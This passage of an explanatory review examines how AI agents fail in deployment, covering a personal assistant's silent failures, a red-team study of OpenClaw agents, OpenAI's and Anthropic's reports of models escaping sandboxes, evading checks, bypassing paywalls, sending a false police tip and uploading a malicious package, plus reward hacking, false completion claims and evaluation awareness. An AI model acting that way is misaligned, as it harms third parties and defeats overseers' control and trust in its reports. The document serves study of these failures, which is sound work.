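5. The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

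There was no crisis, and the job continued past the first step, so there was no missing digest to serve as a clue. The most important repair was a three-character change that sent error messages to a separate channel. The operator argues that removing the malformed character alone would have been cosmetic, because another will always turn up in web content.

In another case, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model answered with instructions for changing a privacy setting on the computer. The operator calls such failures "fail-plausible" and considers them unique to systems with language models, but an ordinary script produced one of the four examples. After a model request failed, the script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. Like the wrong numbers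 in Prokop's aerospace incidents, such a review can be harder to detect than missing output.

Silent errors are common in other agents too. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 reports, from four projects, of bugs that appeared only when a model gave a particular kind of answer and the surrounding software handled it badly. Of these, 108 (42 per cent) were silent errors and 71 were crashes. In one silent error, a coding agent described opening a browser's developer tools and inspecting network traffic, but the user had never given it access to those tools and the software had no record of their use.

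The proportion depended heavily on the software around the model. Silent errors made up 56 of 82 reports for OpenAI's Codex but only 5 of 47 for LangChain, a framework for building agents, where most bugs caused crashes. Users can report a silent error only after they notice it, so the true share is probably higher.

### Who noticed the failures

The operator estimates that people noticed about 70 per cent of the assistant's silent failures by looking at its output, for instance when a digest seemed shallow or an expected analysis did not arrive. The operator then began setting aside half an hour a week to read the output, with no coding allowed, and continued to find more this way than the automated checks did.

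The operator tried giving this job to another language model as a daily reviewer. The reviewer found real faults, including a fabrication, but also reported a complete text as cut off.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 recorded benchmark runs of customer-service agents. In 45 per cent of the failed airline runs and 47 per cent of the failed retail runs, the agent claimed to have completed the task. In telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3 per cent, although other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

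Advani asked five language models to identify the false claims. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, none scored above 0.65. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The five models are now old, and newer ones may do better. For a refund or a booking, checking the database is safer than asking any model to judge the conversation, but a news digest has no database to check against.

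### Why faults between components lasted longest

The operator puts the time that failures stayed silent at 13 hours to 60 days, although one of the outages described was shorter.

| Failure | Time unnoticed or unresolved | What hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging gateway down | 9 hours | Three separate alarms failed, one because of a quiet-hours filter |
| Replies deleted before reaching the user | 13 hours | Every program worked as designed |
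| Watchdog stopped | 7 days | Nothing checked the watchdog |
| Weekly review filled with leftover headings | Weeks | The status file recorded success |
| Backups to an external drive failing | 60 days | The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools |

The 13-hour silence began when the agent wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent was using the file for notes, but OpenClaw treats any text in it as a reason to start periodic check-ins. If nothing needs attention during a check-in, the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway deletes to avoid bothering the user. The model began to answer every message this way, so the user received nothing. Separate tests of the agent's note-taking and the gateway would both have passed.

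The backups failed because macOS denies scheduled jobs access to some files unless the user grants it. Over several weeks the operator tested and rejected six other explanations. The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction and returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. The operating system's log finally showed the cause. The privacy setting in the model's invented instructions happened to be the relevant one.

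Faults inside a single program tended not to last, because a unit test or the next run exposed them. Faults in how programs interacted lasted longer, because each program's tests covered only its own behaviour and nobody had thought to test the particular combination. Adding safeguards creates more combinations to test. For example, the operator built a tool to keep the scheduler in line with the job list, and it caused three incidents by repeatedly adding a duplicate entry.

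Larger collections also suggest that research on agents focuses on different faults from those developers encounter. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) compared 397 failures from research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26 per cent of the GitHub cases but 3 per cent of those in papers. Planning failures made up 0.7 per cent of the GitHub cases and 8 per cent of those in papers. The researchers caution that the two sources may differ in what people report, since a broken connection is easier to see in a log than a poor plan.

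### What the audit measured

Midway through the study, the operator reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks in place beforehand could have caught them.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have prevented it | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Checks added afterwards would block a recurrence | 13 of 15 (87%) |

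In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. The operator concludes that audits prevent old failures from returning but do not predict new ones.

The 0 per cent understates how well the checks worked. Faults that checks catch in time do not become silent incidents, so the sample leaves out most of the checks' successes. The 87 per cent counts partial protection as a success, and it is the operator's judgement about the new checks, not a count of failures they stopped.

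There is better evidence that repairing one fault at a time is not enough. The operator fixed a script that lacked a line needed to load a software library. Two days later, an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. The operator eventually turned many such lessons into incident-derived tests, which are built from past failures and are also used by AI laboratories. By the end of the study, 14 scanners were searching the code for known kinds of mistake, and none of the mistakes they covered had recurred, though the follow-up lasted only weeks.

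A check can also fail silently. For months, 67 governance checks passed because they were running an empty piece of code. The operator discovered this after breaking a rule on purpose to test a new check, which did not detect the violation. Such a test is now required for every new check.

### One system and no count of successes

These findings come from one assistant on one operating system. The operator and Claude classified the incidents without an independent reviewer, and Claude also helped write the postmortems and the paper. Outsiders can use the public code and postmortems to check the counts, but not to check whether the operator noticed every failure. The counts omit any failure that was still silent at the end, so the longest silence may have exceeded 60 days. The 70 per cent figure may also reflect an unusually attentive reader.

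The most serious gap is that *When Errors Become Narratives* does not report how many runs succeeded. If each of the 40 jobs ran once a day, there would have been 2,240 runs in eight weeks, or about one incident per 100 runs. If each ran hourly, there would have been about one incident per 2,400 runs. The record is therefore good evidence of how such a system can fail, but it cannot establish the failure rate.

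### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

The assistant worked for its own operator, who had no reason to trick it. In February 2026, for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to use and attack six agents, also built on OpenClaw. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, and access to email and a chat server. It could run commands freely and rewrite its own instructions.

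The researchers found many failures that involved trusting the wrong person, which none of the operator's five classes covered. One agent, Ash, gave a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. A researcher also persuaded Ash to adopt a written "constitution" that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added instructions, and Ash removed people from the chat server. Ash also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

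Impersonating Ash's owner took several attempts. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's, Ash noticed that the account number was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and Ash deleted its memory files and accepted a new administrator.

The researchers did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people access to an agent. A more careful set-up would have prevented some of these attacks. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen, so they did not estimate failure rates or record every unsuccessful attack. The agents also resisted some attacks. One researcher tried more than 14 variations on a message formatted to look as if someone had switched off the agent's safety filters, and the agent refused every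 time.

False reports of success appeared in both studies. After wiping its local email set-up, Ash said that it had deleted a secret, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

The production record was much better at revealing neglected background work. Scheduled jobs also failed often in *Agents of Chaos* until a software update on 10 February, but people were watching and restarted them. The agents also worked mostly in response to people. One researcher had Ash write to HEARTBEAT.md, the file that later silenced the personal assistant, but the published account doesn't report a similar silence.

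Two weeks is also too short to find out whether an agent keeps its promises. After another agent warned it about a suspicious researcher, Mira said it would stop carrying out that researcher's file requests. The researchers found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so they could not tell whether it would refuse her next request.

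## Long-running models in internal use at OpenAI and Anthropic

The personal assistant and the agents that researchers attacked for two weeks ran on publicly available models. AI companies also use their own models internally, including unreleased ones. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of failures during this internal use. Both blamed many of the failures on persistence, a model's tendency to keep working at a task after it meets an obstacle.

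### A model that did not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is about a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old problem in geometry. OpenAI monitored the model during limited internal use and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed.

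Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach.

In one case the model found a significant improvement while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit them on the public site GitHub. The model followed those rules. The sandbox should have blocked the submission, but after an hour the model found a weakness and posted its work. Earlier models had given up on this step.

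OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did little harm, but no safeguard could have taken the information back, and a future disclosure could include a password.

This failure happened during an internal evaluation, so in a sense a test did produce it, but the contest measures skill at training models, and the run succeeded by that measure. Waymo's collision checks would have passed the school-bus software for a similar reason.

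Persistence makes a breach more likely even when each attempt has little chance of working. If one attempt in a thousand gets past a restriction, a model that stops after three attempts succeeds about 0.3 per cent of the time. A model that makes 500 independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent, against exactly the same restriction. A sandbox's clean record with models that gave up early is therefore weak evidence that it will hold a model that does not. The real odds may be worse, since a model can learn from each refusal, as the customers of Andon Labs' shops did.

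### Acceptable steps that add up to a violation

In another case, OpenAI's model found that other systems had already solved the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. An automatic check blocked its first attempt. The model then changed its approach to evade the check, and wrote both to the user and in its reasoning that this was the purpose.

Many safeguards for AI assistants judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI concluded that this is not enough for runs lasting hours or days, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Accountants have long known this problem. A clerk can steal by adding a company he secretly owns as a supplier, approving its invoice and sending the payment, even though each step is routine.

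A low failure rate per action can also mean a much higher failure rate per run. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single outputs). If the rate were exactly 0.01 per cent and completions were independent, a run of 1,000 completions would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of including at least one circumvention. In practice, a model that starts working around a restriction probably takes several steps, so the circumventions would cluster in fewer runs.

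OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs. This resembles an aging-related bug. A test lasting a few minutes would miss it, just as short trials missed the Patriot's clock error. OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions better and reports that it then stayed aligned through longer runs, but gives no measurements.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI on his blog thezvi, doubts that the model had just forgotten it was not supposed to leave its sandbox. The attempt to get the private solutions supports him, since the model wrote that it was evading a check and so had not forgotten the check. Forgetting is more plausible in the GitHub case, where two sets of instructions conflicted and the model dropped OpenAI's.

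### The pause and the replay

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built tests from the failures and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume the run if the alarm was false. Finally, it made long runs easier for users to inspect.

To evaluate the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. In one miss, the model started a tool with fewer restrictions than the job required. In another, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to colleagues. In a third, it issued a command that could have shut down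 every program it had the power to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI's low severity rating for the third miss seems to give the model credit for a lucky outcome.

The replay is useful evidence that the safeguards work on failures OpenAI had already seen, but much weaker evidence about new ones. The personal assistant's audit has the same limit. In that audit, new checks would have blocked 87 per cent of past incidents, and the old checks had prevented none. OpenAI also cautions that a replayed run does not always go wrong in the same way. A replay without a failure may mean only that the model happened to do something else.

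Limited use then resumed, and OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed. It did not publish the number of runs or hours of use, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for those weeks. It also did not publish how often the model had misbehaved before the pause or how many cases it replayed, and it cited no outside check of its account.

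OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has been tuning them to interrupt less. This is hard with long runs, because a monitor with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each hour would interrupt 63 per cent of 100-hour runs at least once. Users will probably press for a less sensitive monitor as runs get longer. Each adjustment also changes the system for which OpenAI is counting weeks without an incident.

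### Anthropic's report and the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes a broader collection of cases, some from evaluations and some from its staff's own work. It sorts the Claude models' actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required an access token or a fee, and getting around limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

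It attributed most of the behaviour to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. In what appears to be one of the reported cases, a model working on an internal statistics project obtained, without paying, vote totals that the state of Georgia normally charges for. Nobody had asked it to avoid the fee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the model did not touch individual voter records.

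The case that drew the most criticism involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and had little to do with persistence. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

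Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Those instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The omission resembles the missing requirements that NASA's engineers discovered in flight, and a model that remembered its instructions perfectly could have made the same mistake.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the police department's dates. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. Anthropic's report dates the notification a day later. The failure went undetected for 72 days, longer than any of the personal assistant's failures. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

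Anthropic had already described a gap in its monitoring that may help explain the delay. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company acknowledged that its work on monitoring internal agents had not covered evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

An earlier failure went unnoticed for even longer. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic found the transcript only in August because its first search had missed a set of runs that turned out to have internet access.

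After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less like real use, since many working agents have internet access. Anthropic also built tools that blocked all the described cases when tested on them, which is the same kind of evidence as OpenAI's replay. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

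### How often it happens

Two related records from cybersecurity evaluations state how much the models were run, which OpenAI's account does not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent).

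Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, made up of six runs in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. If each transcript is one run, this happened in about one run in 23,500.

The two rates differ by a factor of almost 5,000, and neither is a good estimate for ordinary use. They count different events, and the Institute tested one unusually reckless model with a live connection, while Anthropic's search covered several models and presumably many runs that never reached the internet. In both records, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its general releases. Anthropic also notes that such exercises reward persistence and creativity in getting past obstacles. An agent doing an ordinary task, such as booking travel, has much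 less reason to attack anything.

### Discovery or confirmation

OpenAI called its model's failures novel and argued that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. There is a reasonable case for this, since tests designed around models that stopped at the first restriction gave little warning about one that kept going for an hour. Watching the model also taught staff which sequences of actions to look for.

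Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what happened, but considered none of it unexpected. Alignment researchers have long argued that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire access and remove obstacles, an idea called instrumental convergence. So a model trained hard to finish tasks may treat a restriction as another obstacle, even when it knows its user would object.

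Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, published in September, supports part of each argument. It covers the January break-in and the three incidents from the first search, with runs of about 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found that the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. It concluded that these problems were not a new kind of misalignment, and it had described milder forms of both before. However, its audits before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

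The theory had predicted this kind of failure, but not how often it would happen or in which model it would become serious. OpenAI has made numerical forecasts for its chat models, but its account of the long-running model includes none. A test for this behaviour needed only a task that the model could not finish within the rules, and enough time for it to try. Anthropic admits that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Its earlier tests of agents had included scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, while the failures of 2026 came from models trying to complete their assigned work. On balance, the main thing missing was measurement, although only a model able to work for many hours could have shown how far the behaviour would go.

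Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that OpenAI's safeguards mostly catch attempts without removing the motive, so a more capable model may eventually get past them. Anthropic's experience partly supports this concern. Its live monitors reliably caught replays of its incidents, but a monitor that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

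There is also evidence that training can change the tendency itself. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete tasks, to a greater degree than before the training. Removing such environments should therefore help, and Anthropic has tried to do so. During a month-long freeze in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of its production environments for problems such as rewards for cheating or tasks that did not work.

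In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real internet. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff so that it can investigate the original incidents.

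## Forecasting chatbot misbehaviour before release and checking the forecast

OpenAI researchers have forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and checked the forecasts against real use. Their method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), takes real conversations that users had with an older model and has a new, unreleased model write the next reply. For one model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the data from real use, so that they could not adjust them, even unintentionally, to fit what happened. Few comparisons of tests with operation take this precaution.

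### How deployment simulation works

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The new model writes its own reply to the message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A language model grades every reply, using a fixed set of instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
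5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose the grader flags 40 of 200,000 simulated replies for lying about a tool. The forecast is then 20 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 30 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

The researchers get their operational profile from the old model's users, whereas IBM's Cleanroom testers had to write theirs. It includes requests that no tester would think of. The method still assumes that people will make much the same requests of the new model.

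### Four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models that reason before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate speech, and most of the other nine involved deception, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

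They compared the simulation with two forecasting methods that take fewer resources. One uses difficult prompts, hand-picked from real conversations in which earlier models had responded badly. OpenAI already relied on such prompts for release decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories. The other uses the previous model's rate of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new one.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

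### Predicting the direction of change

When a behaviour's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the hand-picked prompts. Across all 20 categories, including those the prompts do not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of such changes.

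The 92 and 54 per cent figures come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the prompts seven. Three of the 13 involved extremism. No model failed any of the hand-picked extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong each time. That is fair, because a test that every model passes can't be used to predict an increase. But without those three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the prompts seven, a gap that could easily be chance.

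Hand-picked prompts are a weak basis for forecasts because they do not represent ordinary use. GPT-5.4 passed every hand-picked prompt about non-violent crime. The researchers used this result and the record of earlier models to calculate a rate of 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the forecasts' successes and failures for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

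| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, which neither the old rate nor the hand-picked prompts could have done. But across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming nothing would change.

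Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across three releases. This correlation makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both, but the simulation's worst error is much larger.

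The simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where they had changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them. A forecast of a large increase may therefore be a real warning or an error in the simulation.

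To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. The table gives the probability of seeing an advantage at least as large as the simulation's if the two methods were equally good. By convention, researchers look for a value below 0.05.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the last model's rates | Against hand-picked prompts |
|---|---|---|
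| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors found later | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and published all three versions. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. They caution that the 0.047 does not count as confirmation, since they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts registered before release did not clearly beat either rival.

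### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns to earn training rewards in ways its developers did not intend. A user who believes the model has looked something up may trust the answer too much.

The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found the behaviour, so the method would have revealed the problem before release. They knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over the whole period. The test is limited evidence that the audit would find other problems, because it covered only one relatively common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about.

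For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled.

Williams and colleagues traced the source of such errors by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after release. The mix of conversations stays the same, so any difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulated environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users. Any difference between these comes from the change in conversations, since both sets of replies were produced in the same environment.

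The two errors multiply, so if the environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast looks perfect. For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The total error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must have made it look at least eight times rarer than it was (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8).

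The researchers suspect that the main reason was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Remote Agent's testers had a similar problem with their simulators.

Rates also drifted while a model was in use. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this drift may be because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during deployment. The researchers had sampled old conversations from a long period and now think sampling the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

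### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. It can also grow during training. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late version of one model.

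Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as real or as tests. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how people oversee it.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Purpose-built tests |
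|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The purpose-built tests were recognisable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly involved school assignments or users trying out what it could do.

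In the simulation, the model classified 5.1 per cent of conversations as tests, almost the same as in real use, and the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. This similarity to real use is probably the method's clearest advantage over purpose-built tests. The method replays real requests, whose untidiness even a very careful tester would struggle to imitate.

Real use can also look like a test. One reply on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real and simulated deployments.

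### Forecasts from public chats

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly. The researchers therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free use of older OpenAI models.

Forecasts made from about 100,000 WildChat conversations per model were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is surprisingly good for chats two or three years out of date, but well short of what a regulator would want before approving a release.

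Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate. The old conversations contained no calculator hacking, so the behaviour must have come from the new model. For six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, including fabricated facts and false claims of finished work, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

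Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. Forecasts made without it had an average error of 4.0-fold in the misalignment categories, up only slightly from 3.6-fold, but forecasts of how often a model hid its uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Nobody has checked either ranking against the other companies' private conversations, and an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

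### Later releases

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has not always been able to check them. To forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour, it replayed conversations with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. Anyone who publishes forecasts for a fast-changing product will have to choose between improving the measurement and keeping it fixed long enough to test a prediction.

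For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company replayed the same conversations with both the old and the new model and compared the two simulations, so that any error affecting both models equally would cancel out. The simulation predicted 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content, about 30 per cent fewer false claims of finished work, and no calculator hacking. The last forecast deserves some caution because the simulation of GPT-5.4 had also shown very little calculator hacking, although the simulated environment had since improved, with a median error of 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour in a test on GPT-5.5.

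### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had them, about the rate expected from guessing. In tests of two later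 models, with a newer judge, the figure was about 42 per cent.

A simulation that a judge mistakes for real use may still give the wrong rates of misbehaviour, and the evidence on rates is thinner than for chat. When the researchers replayed 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding runs, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulation as it had in reality. This tests the simulated environment but not a forecast for a new model. In July 2026 OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Internal monitoring showed increases "of similar magnitude", but the system card does not give the monitored rates. Some of the replayed runs also came from an earlier version of the same model.

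OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead forecast a decrease. In 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 such actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, but GPT-6 Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised some tasks as tests. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Other models had produced the original traffic, so differences between models may explain part of its lower rate. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed evaluation awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had 57 per cent fewer flags. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so this does not completely rule out an effect of evaluation awareness.

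### Rare failures and missing conversations

The method cannot find very rare behaviour. In the audit after GPT-5.4's release, the researchers assumed they would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003 per cent would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5 per cent. The audit found nothing new, so an undiscovered behaviour could plausibly have occurred at a rate of up to about 0.003 per cent.

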